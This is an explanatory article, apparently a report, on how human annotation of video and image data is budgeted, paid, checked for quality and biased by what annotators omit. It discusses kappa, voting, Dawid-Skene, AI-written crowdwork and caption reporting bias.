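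How much a worker suffers from all this depends on whether they have other income. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European study in which about 8 per cent of data workers relied entirely on this work as their main source of income. In the American survey, 45 per cent had no other job. The two groups aren't comparable, but people who can't afford to lose a project have more reason to accept an unrealistic time limit.

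### A budget for 10,000 clips

Suppose a developer wants labels for 10,000 short clips, with tags for each camera movement and a caption. An annotator needs 12 minutes per clip. One plan is to have three annotators label every clip independently at $50 an hour:

10,000 × 3 × 12 minutes = 6,000 hours, which costs $300,000.

The other plan is to have one expert label each clip at $100 an hour and a second expert spend four minutes reviewing it:

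10,000 × (12 + 4) minutes ≈ 2,667 hours, which costs about $267,000.

So doubling the hourly rate makes the project slightly cheaper, because it needs fewer than half the hours. The first budget pays for three independent answers for each clip, so the developer can see where annotators disagree and use a majority vote to correct a mistake by one of them. The vote doesn't help if all three mistake a zoom for a dolly. The second budget pays for one expert to label each clip and another to review the label, both of whom should know the difference. This gives less information about which clips are hard, since the reviewer has already seen the first expert's answer and may be inclined to accept it.

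The time per clip largely decides which plan is cheaper. Three annotators triple it, while the expert plan adds a fixed four minutes:

| Minutes to label one clip | Three annotators at $50 an hour | One expert and a four-minute review at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $125,000 | $150,000 |
| 8 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 12 | $300,000 | $267,000 |
| 20 | $500,000 | $400,000 |

The three annotators are therefore the better choice for simple tags, and the experts for long captions. This calculation treats experts as working at the same speed as other people, but they may be faster or slower.

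Hourly pay matters just as much. At 12 minutes per clip, the expert plan is cheaper only if experts cost less than 2.25 times as much as the other annotators, or $112.50 an hour against $50. The advertised rates for law, medicine and finance show how far off an estimate could be. The expert plan would cost $64,000 at $24 an hour and $800,000 at $300 an hour.

The expert plan becomes the more expensive of the two if reviewers send back more than one clip in eight for a complete second round of labelling and review. If they send back one in five, the repeated work adds $53,000 to the plan's cost.

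Neither total includes the supplier's margin, project managers, software, annotator training or the cost of writing the specification. If 60 annotators each spend 20 hours learning the camera terms, training adds 1,200 hours, or $60,000 at $50 an hour. A supplier can keep this off the client's bill by not paying for training, but unpaid annotators have a reason to get through it quickly.

### How payment affects the labels

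Piece rates reward speed. Someone who receives $2 a clip earns $10 an hour at 12 minutes per clip and $20 at six. The quickest way to save those minutes is to notice that the subject is getting larger, choose "dolly-in" and move on without checking the background. Hourly pay reduces this temptation, but *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that suppliers may still impose quotas, which bring back the pressure to rush.

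Higher pay often improves the quality of labels, but not always. Early experiments on crowdsourcing platforms found that pay had no effect on quality, but they used relatively easy tasks. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) divided 800 workers among four payment schemes and asked them to spot the differences between pictures. Workers on higher pay did better work. The researchers suggest that people tried harder because they believed careful work was more likely to be accepted. Very high pay may lower quality. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), one worker said that it makes people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them.

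Time spent isn't a good substitute for measuring quality. A budget that allows 12 minutes per clip makes careful work possible but doesn't ensure it. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), workers answered 52 questions about each video in a collection. The researchers compared individual workers' speed with their performance and found a trend so slight that they ignored it.

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested payment and instructions together. They asked 307 people to decide whether each of 100 photographed building entrances was barrier-free for a wheelchair user. One group received only a vague standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Another received rules: no steps, a doorstep of at most 2 centimetres, and a handrail on any ramp. A third received the rules with some details missing. Half of each group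 could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

Accuracy was 74.9 per cent with the vague standard, 76.8 per cent with incomplete rules and 85.6 per cent with full rules. The bonus raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, from 78.2 to 80.1 per cent across all groups. It also slowed people down by 27 per cent, from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds per picture, which suggests they took more care. Clear rules slowed them by 15 per cent and improved accuracy much more than the bonus did.

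Part of that improvement comes from how the researchers marked the answers. One of them had labelled the pictures using the full rules, which only some participants had seen. Someone given the vague standard might reasonably accept a gentle ramp without a handrail and be marked wrong. The experiment therefore shows less about whether rules help people see what is in a picture than about how much worse people score when they haven't seen the standard they are judged by.

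The respondents who found their evaluation unclear were in a similar position, except that their income depended on the result. An annotator who can't see the standard has to work it out from past rejections. If a reviewer believes that any shot in which the subject gets larger in the frame is a dolly, an annotator who correctly marks a zoom loses points and learns to write "dolly-in" next time. If that reviewer checks the work of 50 people, the misunderstanding becomes a systematic error in all 50 people's labels. The evidence for this effect is anecdotal, and none of these experiments measured how often annotators try to please a reviewer by submitting an answer they think is wrong.

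Payment can't solve every problem. A bonus may persuade an annotator to look at a clip again, but an annotator who has never heard of parallax still needs someone to explain it.

### Answers written by AI

Annotators can also save time by having a chatbot do the work. The best recent figures come from surveys. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) paid 250 people to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They flagged participants who copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted text into every open answer, or admitted to using AI. With the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 84 per cent on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that had supplied the workers for ImageNet.

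The samples were small, with about 50 people in each group, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. Some participants may have used it only to improve their grammar. On Mechanical Turk, 41 per cent of participants came from closely related internet addresses, which may point to coordinated accounts. Earlier studies they cite estimated AI use between those two extremes, including 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers on a text summarisation task.

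Preventing workers from using AI is difficult. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use it, the number they flagged fell from only four to none. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the estimate of AI use to at least 27.5 per cent, but 29 per cent of the responses were useless, with answers such as "yes" to open questions or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. For its own annotation project, *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) prohibited AI, blocked browser programs that fill in forms automatically, and flagged anyone who selected and copied text. The paper acknowledges that no procedure can rule out AI use completely.

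Researchers who collect such data don't agree on how to recognise AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. Nearly two-thirds of the 44 took unusually fast completion as a sign, yet the people Xu and Malkin flagged tended to take longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support using speed as a test. More than half of the 44 removed the suspect answers, while six kept them without any special treatment. Since 38 of the 100 had used crowdsourcing to train models, some of this text has probably ended up in training data without being marked as AI-written.

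None of these studies measured AI use on the expert platforms or in video labelling. Rates there could be lower, because Mercor installs monitoring software on its contractors' computers, or higher, because AI can save more time on tasks that take hours. Tags are also harder to check for AI use than captions, because a single word such as "dolly-in" has no recognisable writing style.

AI answers could harm the labels more than ordinary carelessness does. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers resembled one another more than the other answers did, with an average similarity of 0.535 against 0.347 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. People who guess carelessly will often guess differently. But if three annotators give the same clip to the same chatbot and it mistakes a zoom for a dolly, the developer will probably pay for three identical wrong labels.

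## Why agreement between annotators does not show that labels are right

Three annotators may give a clip the same label because they copied the same chatbot or learned the same wrong definition, yet a developer will usually accept a label they agree on. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. They argue that teams often treat agreement as proof of quality when it can only be evidence of reliability. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result is correct. If annotators call every zoom a dolly, their labels are reliable but not valid, like the readings of a bathroom scale that is always three kilograms too high.

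### The usual checks

Most checks begin with repeated labelling, in which several people label the same clip without seeing one another's answers. This exposes carelessness and unclear rules, because both tend to produce different answers. The team then reduces the answers to one, usually by majority vote. Researchers sometimes call the result a "silver label", as opposed to a "gold label", which often comes from an expert.

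As a second check, the team can mix clips with known answers (gold labels) into the ordinary work and count how many each annotator gets right. This can catch a mistake that all the annotators share, because the answers come from outside the group. It works only if the gold labels are correct and the test includes the difficult cases. If a test has fifty clips and none contains a zoom, the team will not find out from it that annotators mistake zooms for dollies. A team also cannot test every clip this way because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, it would not need annotators if it already had the right answers.

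In expert adjudication, a more experienced person settles disagreements. For *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) collected at least three ratings for each of 3,060 pieces of information about machine-learning datasets. A majority settled 95 per cent of them, and the authors decided the other 154. This saves experts' time, but an adjudicator who sees only disputed cases cannot catch a mistake that all the annotators made.

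An audit can find such mistakes if it includes labels that nobody disputed. In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), which describes a dataset of misleading scientific citations, a machine-learning expert checked only labels on which two annotators had agreed. The expert confirmed all of them in one part of the dataset and 83.3 per cent in the other. The paper concludes that agreed labels are "almost always correct", which is too favourable a description of the second part. However, that part had only 15 samples, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

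An audit also has to lead to a correction. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 experts on automated driving for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) and compiled the list of 18 annotation errors that Peng and colleagues later used to assess their method. One of the 18 is the lack of a feedback loop. A quality expert at an annotation company explained that teams can't adjust their approach while they work, "and mistakes get repeated".

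### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who label nearly everything "dolly" will agree most of the time even if they choose the exceptions at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of labelled web documents, gives the usual formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of items to which both annotators give the same label. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

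Suppose two annotators label 100 clips in which the subject grows larger:

| | Second annotator: dolly | Second annotator: zoom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: dolly | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| First annotator: zoom | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 90 clips, so Pₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would choose "dolly" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of clips and "zoom" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so Pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

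If each annotator instead finds only six zooms, with just one in common, they still agree on 90 clips, but chance agreement rises to 0.887 and kappa falls to 0.11. Kappa is just as sensitive in real projects. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), two annotators answered several questions about 240 AI-generated texts on bushfires. On one question they agreed 90.8 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.558. On another, a single disagreement in 240 lowered kappa to 0.798.

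*ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a project on climate disinformation, warns that kappa can be misleadingly low for rare labels. It therefore adds positive agreement, which is twice the number of items that both annotators gave the label, divided by the total number of times they used it. For "zoom", this is 30/40 = 0.75 in the first example and 2/12 = 0.17 in the second. The low kappa in the second example was not misleading, because the annotators rarely labelled the same clips as zooms.

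Kappa is easy to mistake for percentage agreement. Saeeda and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.8 between two researchers as "corresponding to 80% agreement", but the two figures match only when chance agreement is zero. In the first example above, a kappa of 0.8 would have required agreement on about 94 clips.

Correcting agreement for chance does not detect mistakes that annotators share. Suppose two people label 50 pans, 30 dolly shots and 20 zooms, and both get every pan and dolly shot right but call every zoom a dolly. They agree on all 100 clips. Each uses "pan" and "dolly" equally often, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1, even though a fifth of the labels are wrong.

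*Essential-Web* takes a high kappa as a sign that the label definitions are unambiguous. That may be true, but an unambiguous definition can still be wrong, like that of "zoom" in *From Shots to Stories*.

### What a vote can correct

Majority voting works well when people make mistakes independently. Suppose each annotator is right with probability p = 0.8. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

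p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

The same calculation for five annotators gives 94.2 per cent. The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 states the general result. If independent voters are each right more often than not, adding voters makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

If all the annotators call zooms "dolly", however, they vote unanimously for the wrong label. Voting can even lower accuracy. If each annotator recognises a zoom only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time and a majority of five 31.7 per cent. An average accuracy of 80 per cent across all clips could hide this, because zooms may be a small share of them.

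Most groups fall somewhere between complete independence and identical mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine AI models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

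where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. At φ = 1, any number of judges is worth one.

The majority answer of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 items, barely better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9 per cent of the time.

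These judges were AI models, and human annotators may well share fewer errors. But people who learn from the same instructions can all learn the same mistake from them. Saeeda and colleagues' list includes ambiguous instructions and insufficient guidance, which can mislead everyone who relies on them.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

A simple vote gives a film editor and a complete beginner equal weight. The Dawid-Skene method gives more weight to people who seem more accurate, even if the team has no gold labels. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labelled for viewers' boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, used it in four steps:

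1. Estimate the most likely label for each video from everyone's answers.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is complete.

The method can overrule a majority. Suppose two annotators who are right 60 per cent of the time say "dolly", and one who is right 95 per cent of the time says "zoom". If the two labels are equally common, the odds in favour of a zoom are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)², or about 8.4 to 1, so the method would choose "zoom".

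Dawid-Skene can also estimate an annotator's error rate separately for each label, which helps if the annotator recognises dollies well but often misses zooms. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the method with three simulated annotators per item. When their errors depended on the correct class, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1 per cent of the true labels, compared with 79.4 per cent for a majority vote. In a simpler version without adversarial annotators, the figures were 88.7 and 85.4 per cent.

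The calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of one another, given the true label. Suppose ten people label 100 clips, of which 60 are dolly shots and 40 are zooms. Nine people call every clip a dolly shot, and the tenth labels every clip correctly. The first step estimates that all 100 clips are dolly shots. The second step then estimates that the nine never make mistakes and that the tenth is wrong 40 per cent of the time, and repeating the two steps doesn't change these estimates.

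The answers also fit a second explanation, in which the tenth person is always right and the other nine can't recognise a zoom. The model gives the observed answers exactly the same probability under both explanations. The procedure settles on the first because it starts from the majority's answers. A few clips with known answers would show which explanation is right, but those answers have to come from outside the group.

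In Kohli's experiment, Dawid-Skene and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even with access to the correct answers. Dawid-Skene can also do worse than a majority vote when its assumptions about the annotators are wrong. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes two groups of workers, each expert on one type of item and ignorant of the other. The error of a majority vote there falls exponentially as the numbers grow, but the error of Dawid-Skene falls much more slowly. A labelling project could have the same problem if half its annotators knew only drone footage and the other half knew only studio work.

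### How CameraBench tested people

When annotators share a mistake, voting leaves it in place, but training can correct it. Lin and colleagues tested this with about 100 people, half of whom had film experience and scored more than 15 points higher than the rest. The experienced half included professional cinematographers and film students, and the other half included graphic designers, freelancers, and students of literature or computer science. Each person first labelled 30 videos.

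The first 20 participants worked only from written definitions. The others also saw example videos and explanations of difficult cases, and did significantly better. Even the cinematographers found the examples helpful. The two groups took part at different stages of the project, so the examples and explanations may not account for the whole difference.

Applicants then attended lectures and completed five more rounds of 30 videos. After each round, they received a report comparing their answers with the correct ones. Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points for people with and without film experience according to the main text, but typically by 15 to 20 according to an appendix. Training took 20 hours on average, and Lin and colleagues hired only those who completed it.

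In one sample report, an annotator got 284 of 450 answers right, or 63 per cent. The annotator had marked a camera as moving sideways from left to right when it was panning from left to right. A vote among people with the same misunderstanding would have confirmed the wrong label, but this annotator learned of the mistake from the report.

These accuracy figures measure agreement with the consensus that CameraBench's experts reached by discussion. Lin and colleagues describe the later improvement as participants aligning better with the guidelines. They left ambiguous and conflicting movements out of the accuracy calculations, so the figures cover the clearer cases.

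The experts' answers rest on different grounds for different questions. Parallax distinguishes a zoom from a dolly by showing whether the camera moved, regardless of what the experts believe. When the camera looks straight down, the meaning of "forward" is only the team's convention, so a participant who answers differently may have seen the movement correctly and misunderstood only the rule. The boundary between "minimal shaking" and "unsteady" is harder to defend, because there is no physical test for it and no obvious place to draw it. In that case, the consensus mainly ensures that everyone draws the boundary in the same place.

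Discussion helps annotators notice things they missed, but it also means their answers are no longer independent. A confident cinematographer might persuade four colleagues of something false. Recording everyone's answer before the discussion would show how often people changed their minds and whose answer they adopted. Clips from a simulator, or from a film set with a recorded camera path and focal length, would be a better test of whether the labels are right, because the correct answers wouldn't depend on anyone's judgement.

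In tests by Lin and colleagues, software that reconstructs camera movement from ordinary footage was not accurate enough to check zoom labels. MegaSAM, the best of these programs overall, had an average precision of 73.8 for detecting forward camera movement but only 11.1 for zooming in, the same as random guessing.

For the full dataset, two people labelled each video independently and a reviewer resolved their differences. The team also ran random audits, and at least one of the paper's authors reviewed every video. Because those authors had helped write the definitions, they were well placed to notice when an annotator misapplied one, but less likely to notice when a definition was wrong.

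### When disagreement is not a mistake

Arda and colleagues asked 22 annotators to check information from 102 papers about datasets, including licences, languages and methods of collection. Agreement was high for most items, and 61.5 per cent of all decisions were unanimous. But agreement on "publisher" was slightly below chance, at −0.09 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to kappa but more reliable when one answer is much more common than the others. The annotators disagreed systematically. Some took the publisher to be the website hosting the dataset, others the conference or journal, and others the institution where the authors worked.

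All three readings are reasonable, and a person could apply any of them without making a mistake. Arda and colleagues blame the definition, not the annotators. Voting is a poor remedy because the outcome for each paper depends on which readings its three annotators happen to hold, so the same dataset could have conference names in some entries and websites in others. More training would help only after someone had decided what "publisher" means.

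Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. The same split vote can come from any of them. Two people might disagree about a camera movement because one clicked the wrong button, because "forward" has two meanings, or because the background is too dark to show any movement. They might disagree about whether the shot is "moody" because it strikes them differently. Their backgrounds can matter too. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, cite research in which demographic differences influenced what people judged offensive.

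The remedy for a disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. A wrong click can be corrected by a second look, and an ambiguous term needs a better definition. If the clip doesn't contain the answer, annotators need an option such as CameraBench's "I am not sure", because otherwise their guesses would be recorded as confident labels. If annotators honestly judge the same clip differently, there may be nothing to correct.

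### One label or the whole spread

A team can keep everyone's answers instead of reducing them to one. A majority vote labels a shot "moody" whether 55 or 95 out of 100 people call it that, which hides how much they disagreed. The minority answers may come from the only people who understood the question, and the spread of answers helps the team find definitions that need work.

Kohli's experiment shows how a single label can hide disagreement between annotators. Each item had 100 human answers, but only the most common one counted as correct. A model that chose an answer given by 45 people would be marked just as wrong as a model that chose an answer nobody gave.

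The case for giving each clip one label is strongest when the question has a right answer. If 30 per cent of annotators call a zoom a dolly, the disagreement comes from their confusion, not from ambiguity in the clip. A generator trained on those labels could learn the same confusion and produce a zoom for someone who types "dolly" and wants the camera to move. Tests of a model's accuracy also usually need a correct answer to compare against.

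Measuring how opinion is spread is expensive because it takes many annotators. If opinion is evenly divided between two answers, the standard error of the estimated share choosing either one is 29 percentage points with three annotators and 5 with 100. For the 10,000 clips budgeted earlier, three answers per clip would cost $300,000, while 100 would cost $10 million.

Once a team has paid for several answers, though, it has little reason to throw any away. It can publish a single label where something like parallax settles the answer, and keep all the answers for words such as "moody". For a disagreement like the one over "publisher", the team needs to fix the definition before it can justify either choice. Sometimes the best decision is not to use the label. *Misinformation Without Triggers* reports no results that depend on whether a text was responsive, because its two annotators agreed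 on that only 52.5 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.122.

### What published studies disclose

Readers can judge labels only if a study explains how people produced them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025.

| Share of annotation tasks for which the paper | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
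|---|---|---|
| named a measure of agreement | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| released usable guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| described training for annotators | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| described how it resolved disagreements | 22.6% | 24.4% |
| kept the spread of answers as the label | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Disclosure of guidelines nearly doubled, but most papers still didn't provide them. Without guidelines, even a high kappa is hard to interpret, because a reader can't tell what the annotators counted as a zoom. The figures for agreement somewhat understate good practice, since they include tasks with only one annotator, where agreement can't be measured. Some annotators may also have received training that the papers didn't mention.

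The audit's figures could also be too favourable, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human annotation", which may favour studies that take annotation seriously. The guideline figure is uncertain because people who checked a smaller set of papers by hand agreed only 66.2 per cent of the time on whether the guidelines were good enough to repeat the work. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.328 for this question, compared with 0.815 for the question of which agreement measure a paper used.

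Papers that introduce popular datasets seem to disclose more about how the data was labelled. Of the 102 such papers that people checked for Arda and colleagues, 67 per cent included some analysis of annotation quality and 57 per cent gave the number of labels per item. Of another 500 papers, which only an AI model had read, 43 per cent included such an analysis and 41 per cent gave the number of labels.

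## What annotators leave out

A caption can be accurate and still omit the camera's position. Agreement checks won't detect the omission, because annotators who all leave out the position agree with each other. Better training in telling a dolly from a zoom won't prevent it either, because the annotators haven't made a mistake.

### Averaging over a missing property

Let u be a property that captions never mention, such as the height of the camera. A generator trained on those captions learns

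p(x|c) = Σᵤ p(u|c) p(x|u, c).

Here p(u|c) is the share of clips with caption c that have each value of u, and p(x|u, c) is the distribution of clips with that caption and value. The model can still produce every camera height in its training clips, roughly as often as each occurs there, but no word lets a user choose a particular height.

Suppose 1,000 clips carry the caption "A woman sits at a table". The camera is at eye level in 700 of them, above her in 200 and below her in 100. Someone who types the caption and wants a low shot will get one about once in ten attempts. If the captions also omit the lighting, and a lamp lights her from one side in 30 per cent of the clips at every camera height, a low shot with side lighting will turn up about once in 33 attempts.

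Adding "filmed from below" to the prompt may not help. The text encoder may represent the phrase well, but the generator was never trained on clips that pair it with a low camera angle. Another word can sometimes act as a rough substitute. If most clips captioned as showing a "menacing" woman were filmed from below, adding "menacing" makes a low angle more likely, though it will probably change her expression too. Some models also accept a reference image instead of words.

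In practice, a few annotators usually mention a property that the others leave out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips were filmed with a low camera, and annotators note this in 20 of them. Because those 20 captions are correct, the model can learn what "filmed from below" means, if 20 examples are enough. The other 980 clips still include 80 low shots, so when a prompt doesn't mention camera height, the share of low shots falls only from 10 to about 8 per cent. If annotators also wrongly wrote "filmed from below" for 20 high shots, the phrase would produce a high shot half the time.

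The formula describes a model that fits its training data exactly. A real generator may return the most common value even more often than it appears in the clips.

### Why people don't mention what they see

People tend to leave out of a description whatever seems obvious or unimportant, a habit that researchers call reporting bias. They are more likely to caption a photo "At the game today!" than to write that 37 people are standing behind a field. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, explains the habit with the maxims of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1975. According to Grice, cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have evidence for (quality), keep to the point (relevance) and express themselves clearly (manner).

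Annotators often write "a group of cats" instead of "six cats", because counting takes effort and the exact number tells most readers little more. They don't list what is absent, such as parrots in a photograph of a dog and a cat. Most people write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", which suggests that the position matters and leaves open whose left the writer means. When they do give a position, they usually locate the smaller thing by the larger one, as in "a poster above a bed" rather than "a bed under a poster". Captions also tend to leave out what happens before and after the picture, because the writer often has no evidence of what came before, and readers can predict some of what comes next, such as a thrown ball coming down.

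Annotators also don't know what their readers want to find out. Someone who knew that a photograph was meant to announce a newly adopted cat would know what to put in the caption. Kamath and colleagues argue that annotation projects remove this context and leave annotators with only general habits to guide them. They didn't study camera work, but the same reasoning applies, since few people who share a video care how high the camera was.

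### How often captions mention position, number, negation and time

To find out how much captions omit, Kamath and colleagues searched four collections of text. LAION-2B consists of captions scraped from the web, where people had used them as alternative text for images. Crowdworkers wrote the captions in COCO. The other two collections are the training data of the vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, and each mixes several sources. GPT-4 generated much of the text for LLaVA-1.5, and people described pictures aloud for part of Molmo's.

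The researchers searched for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of"; the numbers from two to ten; "not" and "n't"; and "before" and "after". They then read 100 matches of each type from each collection and discarded false ones, such as "jeans under $25". This gave an estimate of how often the text really expresses each kind of information about the picture:

| Training text | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
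|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the single word "black" appears in 3.2 per cent of LAION captions.

These estimates undercount spatial language and negation because the search lists are short and don't include "behind", "next to" or "without". Even 0.1 per cent of two billion captions is about two million, which might be plenty for a model that learns efficiently.

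### Tests on models that read pictures

Kamath and colleagues therefore also tested the models on four tasks. The models had to identify whether one household object was on, under, left of or right of another (412 pictures) and count between two and ten objects (507 pictures). They also had to choose the one true caption from four of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red" (800 pictures) and decide whether a picture showed the moment before or after some event (200 pictures). Pairs of experts answered every question correctly.

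| Percentage correct | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION to match pictures with captions, does worse than guessing on negation because it ignores the word "not" and picks a colour or other attribute that the object has.

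Ten open models, six of them versions of OpenCLIP, trailed people by 54 points on average, though the better Molmo model trailed by only about 27. The share of captions that mention a property only partly predicts the scores. Molmo's training text mentions positions half as often as LLaVA-1.5's, yet Molmo is far better at recognising them. This may be because its data also includes the coordinates of objects, which the word search didn't count.

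Across 32 versions of OpenCLIP of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion pictures, more computing sharply reduced errors in naming objects but brought no improvement on position or time. The error rate on negation stayed near 87 per cent. Counting improved, but at that rate OpenCLIP would need several orders of magnitude more computing to match people. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered the scores for position, time and counting, and the score for negation stayed below the level of guessing.

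The paper's title goes further than this evidence. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such trends can break at larger sizes, and the larger LLaVA-1.5 model scored 24 points higher on position than the smaller one. OpenCLIP's training method may also contribute to the problem. The model only has to pick the right caption from a batch, and the main subject is usually enough for that, so it can succeed without learning "left of" even when a caption includes it. The best commercial models do far better than OpenCLIP, but their makers haven't published the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or better descriptions made the difference.

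### Asking for what people omit

COCO's annotators were told not to describe what might have happened in the past or future, and almost none of their captions mention time. To test how instructions alone change captions, Kamath and colleagues had four groups describe the same 100 COCO pictures. One group received COCO's original instructions. Another received those for LLaVA-1.5, and a third received those for PixMo (part of Molmo's data), both of which ask for the number and positions of objects. The last group received new instructions asking for all four kinds of information.

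| Captions out of 100 that mention | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO instructions | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 instructions | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo instructions | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New instructions | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The researchers report that the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions elicited two to three times as many counts and positions. Their figures support this for positions, but counts less than doubled. Negation and references to time increased much more, which shows that people can easily supply this information when asked. They mostly supply only what the instructions name, so a labelling specification that asks for lighting probably won't also yield camera height.

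Requiring longer captions is a poor substitute. When the researchers kept COCO's instructions but raised the minimum from eight words to 50, the share of captions with these details roughly doubled, to 20 per cent for positions and 50 per cent for counts. None of the 50 captions included negation or referred to time.

More complete descriptions should also make better models, but the evidence for this is modest. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39 per cent of which involved counting, the same share that annotators produced when following their instructions. The model's counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4, compared with 50.7 after training on the same amount of ordinary LLaVA data. The 3.7-point difference is about 19 pictures. The extra examples came from an existing set of counting questions, and nobody has yet trained a model on captions written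 to the new instructions.

Developers now give similar instructions to the models that write most training captions. According to the *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), the image editor's developers considered ordinary alternative text insufficient and required captions to state the lighting, artistic style and camera angle. *DetailMaster* (2025) suggests how much this could add. It compared the captions in two existing datasets with a fuller list of details for the same pictures, and found that the captions lacked 60 per cent of scene details, such as background, lighting and style, and 93 per cent of the positions.

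Instructions can also cause omissions. *Lens* (2026) used a captioning model to describe the 800 million images used to train the generator of the same name. The model was asked to mention objects, their relationships and "possibly" their number, and told never to say that an image contains no text. This keeps a useless phrase out of millions of captions, but it also removes one of the few negations that a captioning model might write without being asked.

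### Whether generators have the same problem

The caption counts also apply to generators, because a caption that doesn't mention the camera lacks that information for every model trained on it. The test scores apply less directly. A generator has to predict where the cat and the dog are, so "left of" helps it whenever the words appear, whereas OpenCLIP can match images with captions without using those words. But many generators process prompts with CLIP's text encoder, and *Why Settle for Mid* (2025) attributes misplaced objects to both the training data and that encoder's poor handling of spatial relations.

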